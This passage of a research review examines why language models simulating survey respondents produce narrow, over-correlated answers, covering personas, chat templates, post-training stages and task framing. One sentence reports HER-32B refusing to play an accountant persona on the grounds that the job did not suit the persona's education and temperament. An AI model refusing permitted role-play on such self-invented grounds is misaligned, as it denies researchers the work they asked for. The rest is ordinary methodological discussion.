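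| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | LID | Fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
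| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight populations are more clustered than people and have an LID between 4.6 and 7.3, at most about half the human figure. The personas' prompts may explain both results. Each prompt gave one of three levels for each of the five traits the questionnaire measures, which allows 243 combinations. If a model answered from those levels and ignored the other attributes, its 1,144 personas would form at most 243 clusters that differ in about five ways.

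MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, had an even spread and a higher LID than people, but it reached only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. It also used the five answer options more evenly than people did and followed its assigned traits poorly. Answers picked largely at random would look similar because they vary in many ways but rarely form the combinations that real people give.

The comparison between the personas and the human sample is imperfect. A random sample of 1,144 people would miss some of the 2,058 neighbourhoods, so a target of 1.00 is slightly too strict. The people were all American, while the personas came from several countries and combined attributes at random. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of collapse conservative, because a worldwide population would be harder to cover. But even a faithful simulation of people with randomly combined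 attributes might not resemble the American public. As a partial check, they gave Qwen3-32B profiles based on the 2,058 participants, and its answers still formed separate clusters, whereas the human answers were spread out.

### Fidelity and exaggerated traits

All five models with fidelity above 0.9 produced trait gaps of more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. A model can keep every high persona above every low one by pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale, but the resulting high fidelity score comes with few simulated people in between.

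The gap is measured in standard deviations, so it also grows when scores within each group vary less. Average scores on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points, so a gap of 13.7 standard deviations requires a standard deviation of 0.29 points or less within the groups. If Qwen3-32B's gap for extraversion was typical, its extraverts must have been almost equally extraverted.

Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups, and note that psychologists describe a difference of 2 as huge. This comparison overstates how much the models exaggerate, because it uses groups such as men and women, who were not selected for their scores. If researchers sorted people into thirds by their score on a trait, and the scores followed a bell curve, the gap between the top and bottom thirds would be about 4.1. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are close to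 that figure. The other five high-fidelity models still exaggerate, with gaps roughly two to three times that size.

Across the eight models, those with higher fidelity tended to have somewhat higher coverage (a rank correlation of about 0.5), so the trade-off doesn't extend to coverage either. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest fidelity and the lowest coverage, so ignoring the persona did not make its simulated population more like a human one.

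### More personas and other tasks

A small sample could miss parts of the human range by chance, so Xiao and colleagues recalculated the measures for samples of 50 to 1,100 personas. As the samples grew, the values for people soon stabilized, while the simulated populations gained little coverage or complexity and their Hopkins scores moved further from 0.5.

Additional simulated respondents may duplicate existing ones. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), each persona had four attributes, and 500 personas produced only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Repeated answers to the same prompt were nearly identical, so a panel of 500 effectively had at most 120 different respondents.

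Richer persona descriptions make simulated populations more like real ones, but differences remain. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compared personas with about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. Personas based on real users' histories were about thirty times closer to the reviewers' overall distribution of preferences than personas that a model wrote freely, but they still covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of that distribution. The average similarity between personas was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 between matched real users.

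A model's ranking also changed with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B was the most clustered model on the personality questionnaire, where 84% of its answers were the neutral "3". On the moral dilemmas, it had the highest LID of the eight models (45.3) and used the five options almost equally often. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the questionnaire but the lowest LID on the dilemmas (15.1), giving every persona the same answer on 17 of the 131. Similarly, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that the strongest model depends on the research question.

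Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so a wide range of model answers is not necessarily realistic. The assigned political leaning explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral answers, so CoSER-Llama-8B's wide range could come largely from noise or from other attributes.

The self-introductions allow a more direct check, because each persona wrote three. The researchers measured seven features of style, including length, hedging and emotional words, and calculated how much of the variation came from differences between personas. This share was 51% for Qwen3-4B and 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. Most of MiniMax's variation was therefore within-instruction diversity, and one persona's three introductions differed almost as much as introductions by different personas. Qwen3-4B's personas were more distinct in style, but 14% of its introductions opened with the same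 template.

Across the models, 89% of introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. These counts come from keyword matching, so they miss indirect hints such as an expensive neighbourhood. HER-32B refused to play one accountant, on the grounds that the job was inconsistent with the persona's lack of education and that a neurotic, disagreeable person probably wouldn't suit accounting.

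Xiao and colleagues did not run the models without personas, so these measurements cannot show whether assigning a persona narrowed the answers. They also did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Coordination and divergence games

Ballestero and colleagues did include a no-persona condition. Besides the free choices described earlier, their experiment had a coordination game, which rewarded participants for matching another participant's answer, and a divergence game, which rewarded them for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

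| Incentive | People | Copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The comparison with people is imperfect because two human answers come from people with different lives, while two copies of a model are the same system given the same prompt. A closer human equivalent would be one person who answers twice with no memory of the first time. Comparing the model with a group of people still matters to someone who wants to replace that group with repeated calls to one model.

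The models responded to the incentives. When choosing a positive number freely, they picked 1 only 6% of the time, but 79% of the time when they had to match another model. They found it harder to give different answers from each other. Two copies that reason the same way will also avoid the obvious answer in the same way, and Gemma3-27B matched its own copies 93% of the time when the aim was to differ.

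In principle, choosing at random solves this problem. If both players choose uniformly among n answers, they agree 1/n of the time, which is about 8% for months and 4% for letters of the alphabet. The researchers asked models, without mentioning a value or role, to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12%, from 26% for the same models in the divergence game.

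For the persona test, Ballestero and colleagues drew 50 of their human participants and described each one's gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education in a prompt. Fourteen models answered every question once as each persona, under each incentive. Agreement between copies fell towards the human rates under all three incentives. The copies still agreed more often than people did, including when they were rewarded for differing.

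The persona prompts also described the other player in the two games as "another person", whereas the main experiment used "another LLM". This change probably does not explain the fall in agreement, because when tested alone it raised agreement between copies by 1.2 percentage points when the aim was to differ and had no reliable effect when the aim was to match.

Across all pairs of models, personas did not help in the divergence game and made the models worse at matching. Personas may not have helped with divergence because different models already tend to give different answers. They agreed only 8% of the time without personas, which left little room for improvement. A persona might even make two models agree more often, for example if both answer "Houston" when given the persona of a retired teacher from Texas.

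The fall in agreement between copies is good evidence that a set of personas can make one model's pooled answers more varied. It doesn't show how much a single persona's answers vary, because each persona answered each question only once under each incentive.

### Links between beliefs

Simulated people can also have opinions that fit together too neatly. Someone who favours higher taxes may be more likely to favour gun control, but many people hold one view without the other. Political scientists call how tightly such opinions go together "constraint". In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) used 52 questions to compare constraint in 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

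They measured constraint in two ways. One is the share of all variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension, the first principal component, can explain. For p questions that all correlate equally at r, that share is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair gives the leading dimension a 12% share of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 gives it 51%. The other measure is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and falls towards 0 as some become predictable from others. On both measures, the simulated respondents were substantially more constrained than people. The leading dimension also explained too much of the variation in their answers, which lacked much of the secondary structure in human opinion.

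Barrie and Cerina report that conditioning on persona traits reduced constraint far more in the models than in people. It would be easy to conclude that personas loosened the links. But conditioning here is a statistical control, which compares respondents who share the same traits, and all the simulated respondents already had personas. The links between two opinions A and B divide into two parts, in the same way as entropy:

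Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | T)] + Cov(E[A | T], E[B | T])

T stands for the traits, E for an average and Cov for covariance, which measures how much two answers rise and fall together. Suppose every simulated graduate supports two policies and every non-graduate opposes both. The two opinions correlate perfectly, but everyone with the same education gives the same answers, so controlling for education removes the entire correlation. It would remove much less among real people, who disagree with others of the same education. The result suggests that simulated opinions depend on demographic traits far more than people's opinions do, and that the personas may be a source of the strong correlations between opinions.

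Demographic traits are probably not the only reason simulated answers correlate too strongly. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compared correlations within groups of respondents, which leaves out differences between the groups. The simulated correlations were still stronger than the real ones in 98.2% of 738 comparisons. In its opinion surveys, the median strength was 0.13 for people, 0.48 for Claude Opus 5 and between 0.64 and 0.70 for three open models. The paper's proposed explanation is that when a model answers several questions in one reply, it predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, and may stay consistent with them. Asking each question in a separate call would remove that influence.

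Links between traits and answers are sometimes weaker in simulated populations than in people. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people's skill with numbers had a correlation of about 0.28 with their answers to one question about risky choices. The correlation was about 0.11 for OpenAI's model with demographic profiles. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) concludes that evaluators should treat a structure cleaner than human data as a failure. A missing link can mislead a researcher just as badly.

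### One answer or a whole distribution

One result seems to show that personas make a simulation worse. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a preprint by researchers at Prolific, which recruits people for online studies and so has a commercial interest in the question. They surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products, interviewed them with the help of an AI, and then tried to reproduce the survey answers with a model. Simulating each participant from a demographic persona roughly tripled the distributional error (the distance between the simulated and real shares of each answer) compared with asking the model once for the whole population's distribution of answers.

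The condition that added personas also required the model to give a single answer for each person instead of estimating percentages. For example, people with a certain profile might split 45%, 35% and 20% among three brands. A model with accurate estimates of these shares can report them when asked for percentages. If it has to choose one brand and always chooses the most likely, the simulated shares become 100%, 0% and 0%. This still identifies the most popular brand, which may be why the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution was among the best at predicting the most popular answer.

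The researchers tested the answer format separately by asking each persona for a probability distribution, which cut the error by 35% to 48%. If that cut applies to the tripled error, the personas' error fell to 1.6 to 2 times the baseline, and the format accounts for half to three-quarters of the extra error. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models match human distributions much better when asked for a distribution than when asked for one answer.

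Some of the error remained, so the personas may have done harm. Andrew Gordon, the paper's first author, describes the personas as collapsing onto stereotyped answers. Adding transcripts of the participants' interviews halved the loss of variance, but the result was still less accurate than the single request with no persona. To isolate the persona's effect, researchers would need to ask the model for 996 single answers without a persona. Those answers might be just as narrow, since GPT-4o's repeated answers were narrow in tests by Jang and colleagues.

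### Differences between groups and within them

Some researchers report that simulated groups differ too much from one another, while others report too little variety. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found both problems in synthetic respondents, which tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

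The two findings are compatible. Suppose that 55% of older people and 45% of younger people support a policy. A model that makes every older persona support it and every younger persona oppose it widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 100. If the groups are the same size, overall support is still 50% and the pooled entropy is still 1 bit, but the entropy within each group falls from 0.99 bits to zero.

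*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* measured the variety within groups directly. Its survey asked respondents to choose a pair of options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents from the same group. This fits the over-determination reported in *Answering the persona, not the person*.

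The differences between simulated groups often don't match those between real groups. On the most divisive of the Korean questions, about environmental policy, the personas put demographic groups in the same order as the survey in only 10 of 22 comparisons. Only 32% of personas aged 60 and over supported option A, the lowest share of any group. Among real respondents, 53% of that age group supported it, compared with 49% of those aged 19 to 29.

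In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they were less accurate for ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Personas can therefore make a simulated population more varied without making it more accurate.

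Studies seem to disagree about whether personas narrow a model's output mostly because they compared different things. Xiao and colleagues and Barrie and Cerina compared personas with people, so their results show how far simulations fall short, but not why. The Prolific study had a condition without personas but also changed the answer format. The Korean question and the games between copies of one model come closest to testing the persona instruction itself, and in both, pooled answers varied more with personas than without. Neither comparison reports how much one persona's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

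## Whether training, prompt format or task framing explains the narrowing

A model's answers may vary little for reasons other than a value or persona instruction. The main candidates are post-training, the chat format around the request, and the story in which the task is set, all of which can strongly affect what a model writes. But most comparisons with a no-instruction baseline keep the model, format and task the same, so these factors alone cannot explain a difference between the two conditions.

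### The test for a rival explanation

Suppose a base model and an assistant made from it answer the same question both with and without a value statement. The table gives two invented results for the assistant.

| | No value statement | Value statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 bits | 2.5 bits | −0.5 |
| Assistant, result A | 1.0 bit | 0.5 bits | −0.5 |
| Assistant, result B | 1.0 bit | 0.1 bits | −0.9 |

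In both results, post-training removes 2 bits from the answers given without a value statement. In result A, the value statement removes the same half bit from either model, so post-training explains why the assistant's answers are narrow but not why the value statement narrows them further. In result B, the value statement removes 0.4 bits more from the assistant than from the base model. Post-training then explains part of the narrowing, because it interacts with the instruction. In symbols, the interaction is

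[D(1,1) − D(0,1)] − [D(1,0) − D(0,0)]

D is diversity. The first number in each bracket is 1 if the instruction is present, and the second is 1 if the rival factor is present.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how the drop in entropy is measured. In result A, the value statement removes the same number of bits from the base model and the assistant, so there is no interaction in bits. There is a large one in percentages, because the statement removes 17% of the base model's entropy and 50% of the assistant's. Very narrow defaults cause a similar problem, since an assistant that starts with 0.3 bits of entropy cannot lose half a bit.

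A rival factor can also explain a difference without interacting with the instruction, if it changes whenever the instruction does. For example, adding a value statement makes a prompt longer and adds new words. The birdsong placebo given to coding agents controlled for length, and the prompts that described a value without naming it controlled for keywords.

### Preference training and simulated individuals

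Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters each. In most pairs, both models were trained to follow instructions, but only one was also trained on preferences, or judgements by people or another model about which of two answers is better. The paper calls the preference-trained models "aligned".

One task was to name the colour most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In an earlier experiment, people had done this twice for each of 199 words. Each model also answered twice, in each of 150 contexts that stood for different people. The researchers then compared two distances between colours, the one between a person's own two answers and the average one between different people's answers. For each word, the score is

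d = (1/S) Σ_s |ΔE_internal(s) − ΔE_population| / √2

S is the number of people and ΔE is the perceived distance between two colours. If everyone has the same mix of associations, one person's two answers differ about as much as answers from two people, and Murthy and colleagues call the population homogeneous. If each person has a settled association, one person's two answers are much closer together than answers from different people. The score is meant to capture differences between individuals, not the total variety of answers.

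People scored 15.82, and no model scored near that. For every model, two answers from one persona differed about as much as answers from two personas. These two distances were nearly equal across words, with correlations from 0.93 to 0.99, so changing the persona added little diversity.

The aligned models generally scored lower than their partners, by 0.495 on average. If that coefficient is in the same units as the human score, it is only 3% of that score, and preference training would explain little of the gap between models and people.

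The other task was to judge, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used such answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of a word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered it in models by 0.079 on average, and most models showed no more variety for politicians than for animals.

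This experiment came close to testing the interaction. It gave both kinds of model demographic personas, unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, scrambled versions of such sentences, or no added context. Unrelated and scrambled text increased the diversity scores more than personas did. But the researchers estimated the effects of context and alignment separately and did not report whether a persona affected the aligned models differently. They also excluded the only true base model because it gave too many invalid answers, so the results mainly concern preference training rather than post-training as a whole.

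### Diversity after each stage of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers the earlier stages. It follows Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through three post-training routes that start from the same base model. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it based on the answers it produces. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Diversity is measured as the average semantic distance between 16 answers to the same prompt.

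| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model learned from the answers of only two other models, while the ordinary assistant learned from a wider mix. The same method therefore removed different amounts of diversity with different data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning has no inherent bias towards narrowing, and can make a model's answers more varied if they were less varied than the target data.

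Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, just 38% of the drop remained on a set of short programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can also change in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, the reasoning model's length-corrected distinct score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average semantic distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

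These measurements involve no value or persona instructions. They show that post-training can produce the narrow default from which such an instruction starts.

### Base models and assistants on Reddit

Kang and colleagues compared base models with assistants that had to play a person. Each model wrote eight possible next comments for each of 1,024 Reddit conversations. The Vendi score is the effective number of different comments, so it can be at most eight. MAUVE measures how close the models' comments are to the ones people wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1.

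| Model | Vendi, base | Vendi, assistant | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.39 | 4.76 | 0.965 | 0.695 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.20 | 5.08 | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.47 | 4.42 | 0.956 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.40 | 4.12 | 0.967 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.47 | 3.46 | 0.957 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.35 | 3.33 | 0.955 | 0.777 |

Every assistant's output was less varied than its base model's and less like people's. The true loss of diversity may be larger, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before scoring.

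The base model also predicted human comments better than the Qwen3-14B assistant did. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about each token as a number of equally likely options. The assistant's perplexity was 3.3 on its own comments and 86 on people's, while the base model's was 21 on its own comments and 13 on people's.

Kang and colleagues explain these results by describing a base model as a mixture of speakers. In its first stage of training, a model minimises the average of −log p(u | c), where u is what someone wrote and c is what came before. This penalises the model for giving a low probability to anything people write. If 70% of replies to a comment agree with it and 30% mock it, the best prediction is 70% and 30%, and replies sampled from that prediction will be about as varied as the real ones. Post-training for a single voice weakens the match between the model's predictions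 and what people write.

More diverse output isn't always closer to human text. In conversations about booking restaurants and finding attractions, the Qwen2.5-14B assistant was much less diverse than its base model (a Vendi score of 2.57 compared with 4.94) but slightly closer to human text (a MAUVE score of 0.75 compared with 0.71).

The base models received only the transcript, ending with the name of the next speaker, while the assistants received a chat prompt with an instruction to simulate that person. The difference in their output could therefore come from post-training, the chat format, the instruction or some combination. Testing whether the instruction mattered would require having an assistant continue the bare transcript and giving a base model a description of the speaker.

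### An assistant's opening in a base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how a small cue affects base models. They asked three base models to complete the phrase "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and did the same for nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. In another version, they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the phrase, as an assistant might. Each model wrote 100 completions per topic.

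With the bare phrase, the metaphors for time included a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant's opening, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Averaged over the topics, the version with the assistant's opening produced the most similar answers in all three models. The effect was weaker for some topics, such as hope, where the most common image appeared in only 29% to 34% of completions.

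So a cue about who is speaking can narrow a model's output before post-training, which means post-training cannot be the only explanation. Placing three well-known metaphors, such as "Love is a battlefield", before the phrase also narrowed the answers, while more unusual examples narrowed them less. The speaker cue and the well-known metaphors may both make conventional text more likely. The first stage of training for recent base models may also have included chatbot conversations, which could be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

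Fortier and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning reveals preferences a base model already has. They fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they tested. For each of four test topics, the model then favoured one image that had not appeared in the examples. When they added one food metaphor per topic, including one that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not pick up the new images and compared time to a river 48% of the time. It did learn the sandwich image once the training data contained five to seven copies of that example, so fine-tuning can also introduce a new preference with enough repetition. The experiment covers only five topics and uses far less training data than developers normally do.

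### Two opposite predictions about post-training

Post-training could plausibly make the narrowing effect of an instruction larger or smaller. If graders reward answers that visibly comply, an assistant should favor the obvious ways to express a stated value more than a base model does. But if a base model is a mixture of many speakers, a persona instruction should exclude more of them and so narrow the base model's output more. An assistant's default output may already be so narrow that a new persona widens it.

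Existing comparisons between models cannot settle whether training, prompt format or task framing explains the narrowing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found an interaction between model and prompt. Telling a model that it was the most creative person greatly raised originality in Grok 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not in every model. However, the models differ in size, data and design as well as in post-training, and originality is not the same as variety across repeated answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* cites a finding that assistants predict people best where one answer dominates, while base models do best where answers are spread out. That finding concerns how well each kind of model suits a question, not how either responds to a persona.

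### Chat templates

An assistant does not receive a user's request as plain text. Software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether this wrapping reduces diversity. They kept each request the same and presented it in four ways:

- **Full template:** the markers the model saw in training.
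- **Fake template:** the same layout, with meaningless strings in place of the markers.
- **Minimal dialogue:** the plain words "user" and "assistant" around the request.
- **Plain request:** no wrapping.

Across five assistants and nine tasks, diversity was lower with the full template than with the plain request in 41 of 45 comparisons. The figures below are the average semantic distances between ten answers to each prompt for six of the tasks, averaged over the five assistants.

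| Task | Plain request | Full template | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | 0.293 | 0.268 | 8% |
| Simple explanations | 0.288 | 0.203 | 30% |
| Factual questions | 0.329 | 0.223 | 32% |
| Stories from a writing prompt | 0.481 | 0.378 | 21% |
| Short everyday stories | 0.431 | 0.246 | 43% |
| Story endings | 0.403 | 0.245 | 39% |

(The other three tasks were news, travel and book suggestions. Some of their published entropies exceed the maximum possible under the stated formula, so only the direction of the difference is clear.)

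The researchers also measured the entropy of next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of answers to 128 requests. Entropy was lower with the template, and the reduction began early in the answer. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat the template as a signal to answer like their training examples. Early choices then limit later ones, because each token depends on those before it. For example, a story that opens with a lonely lighthouse keeper has fewer likely continuations than one that has not begun.

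Both the layout and the exact markers affect how varied the answers are. In three models on three tasks, the plain request gave the most varied answers. Minimal dialogue gave much less varied answers than the plain request, but more varied ones than either template.

Part of the extra variety without a template may come from worse answers. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model with the usual template, then tested it with and without the template. Without it, the model's score fell from 39% to 24% on school mathematics problems and from 31% to 16% on following precise instructions, but rose from 16% to 30% on a programming test. When they trained another copy without templates, so that plain requests matched its training, only about 30% of the diversity gain remained in its short everyday stories. This copy still gave more varied answers to factual questions than the one trained with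 templates, even when both received plain requests.

### Whether the format interacts with an instruction

Most experiments that compare a persona or value statement with a baseline use the same template in both conditions, so the template can explain a difference only if it changes the effect of the statement. Yun and colleagues tested an instruction to be creative and measured three of the four combinations of template and instruction needed to check for such an interaction. The table gives the semantic distances for one small Llama model.

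| Task | Template | Template and creativity instruction | Plain request | Plain request and creativity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanations | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.300 | not measured |
| Stories from a writing prompt | 0.329 | 0.343 | 0.477 | not measured |
| Short everyday stories | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.377 | not measured |

The instruction raised diversity under the template, but by less than removing the template did. For everyday stories, the increase was 0.03. The instruction's effect on a plain request is unknown. The same increase there would mean that the template doesn't change the instruction's effect, while an increase of 0.10 would mean that the template suppresses most of it.

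Changing the prompt format can also change the persona instruction. The full template for Qwen2.5-7B includes a system prompt that names the model and calls it a helpful assistant, which is a short persona instruction, and the plain request leaves it out. This instruction is probably not the main cause of Qwen's loss of diversity, because Llama 3 8B lost about half its diversity on everyday stories without one, and Qwen lost only slightly more.

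Removing one part of the format may not be enough to make answers more varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the researchers made the reasoning model answer without writing out its reasoning but kept the rest of the chat format. Its accuracy fell, and on almost every task its answers were no more varied. The two results are compatible because a model may respond to the marker that opens its turn whether or not it reasons afterwards.

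### One investigation told as three stories

The story around a task may influence an agent more than its persona does. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same structure. Each has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving. In one game a student traces a disease outbreak on an island, in another a support engineer looks for an IT fault, and in the third a detective investigates a diamond theft in a mansion.

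Each of the ten personas described a way of learning, such as quick and intuitive or careful and thorough. Three models played every persona in seven scenarios of each game, three times each, for 1,890 sessions in all. The table gives the range of the three models' averages for each kind of information-gathering action, as a share of all actions.

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
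| Disease outbreak | 21–27% | 29–39% | 3–6% |
| IT fault | 52–63% | 6–8% | 4–7% |
| Diamond theft | 36–46% | 14–21% | 14–19% |

For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance as the persona did. Across all four actions, the persona explained more than the story in only one case, the moving action in Llama 3.1 70B, and the difference was slight. These results fit the earlier suggestion that detailed task instructions can outweigh a persona.

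Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to associations in the models' training text, such as medicine with consultation and IT with documentation. To test whether the verbs on the menu were responsible, they replaced them with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA". The patterns remained in all three games, and talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52% of actions. Even when the prompt required at least 60% of actions to be of one kind, that action's share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

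The games are not perfectly matched. The IT game has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, but that difference is too small to explain such a large gap in how much the agent talks. More importantly, the agent's role changes with the story. "Student", "engineer" and "detective" are themselves short persona instructions, so the role may explain some of the variance attributed to the story.

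### Personas with and without action words

The effect of a persona rarely carried over from one game to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them correctly in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

Wang and colleagues measured how well a persona carries over between games by describing each agent's behaviour with 16 features, such as the share of reading and the number of locations visited. They subtracted each game's average from the persona's features and rescaled them, then correlated these profiles for each pair of games. Consistency is the average of the three correlations, and it is high if a persona differs from the average agent in the same way in every game.

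They then rewrote a sociable persona without its concrete action words. The original persona preferred to learn through "conversation and discussion", while the rewritten one valued "dialogic sense-making". With GPT-4o, consistency fell 95%, from 0.22 to 0.01.

The percentage overstates the result. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the scores were above 0.33, so the original score of 0.22 was not clearly better than chance. Most of the drop came from one pair of games. The new wording is also much harder to read, which could weaken a persona whether or not the wording names an action. The score for a second persona, which emphasised covering every source, fell 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. That supports the finding, but elsewhere the paper reports a consistency of about zero for this persona with GPT-4o and does not explain the discrepancy.

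### Which actions occur and how much runs vary

The story interacts with the persona, since the same persona changes behaviour differently in different games. But this interaction is in which actions agents take, not in how diverse their behaviour is. An average of 60% reading could come from ten identical runs, or from five runs with 30% reading and five with 90%. Wang and colleagues averaged the three repeated runs before comparing the variance due to story and persona, which removed the variation needed to distinguish these cases. They also had no condition without a persona, so the results cannot show whether adding one narrowed the agents' behaviour in any of the stories.

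Their sessions could still provide some of the missing evidence. Each combination of model, persona, story and scenario has three runs, which is enough to estimate roughly whether some stories make repeated runs more alike. Testing for narrowing would require new sessions without a persona to compare with.

### Crossing instruction, format and training stage

Post-training and chat templates remain plausible explanations for why a model's default output is narrow. Neither has yet been shown to explain the further effect of an instruction, and the metaphor experiment shows that a cue can narrow a model's output without post-training. Task framing remains a plausible explanation for what agents do and for why a persona's effect changes from task to task, but its effect on the variety of repeated runs is unknown.

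The explanations predict different results, so an experiment could test them directly by combining each instruction with each prompt format at each stage of training. Olmo 3 is suitable because its developers have published versions from each stage. Each version would answer the same questions many times with no added text, with a placebo, and with each of two opposed value statements. It would do this both with a plain request and with a chat format.

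| Explanation | Base model, plain request | Assistant, plain request | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training makes instructions narrowing | No narrowing | Narrowing | Narrowing |
| The chat format makes instructions narrowing | No narrowing | No narrowing | Narrowing |
| The instruction narrows any model | Narrowing | Narrowing | Narrowing |
| The effect depends on how narrow the default is | Most narrowing | Less narrowing | Least narrowing, or widening |

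"Narrowing" means lower diversity than in the same cell with the placebo. This comparison separates the effect of the value's content from the effect of adding text. If opposed values had opposite effects, the content would matter more than the presence of an instruction. A difference between the last two columns would show that the format changes the instruction's effect.

Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the value statement would have to be written as ordinary text, such as "The next reply is by someone who values security." The chat format could use the plain words "user" and "assistant", which also work with a base model. The researchers would need to score correct or acceptable answers separately, since a base model's extra variety may partly be errors.

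The experiment would also have to be large, because estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference between two cells takes four times as many measurements. If each cell has n independent measurements with variance σ², the difference between two cells has variance 2σ²/n. An interaction is the difference between two such differences, so its variance is 4σ²/n. Matching the precision of the simple difference therefore takes twice as many measurements per cell, and the experiment has four cells instead of two.
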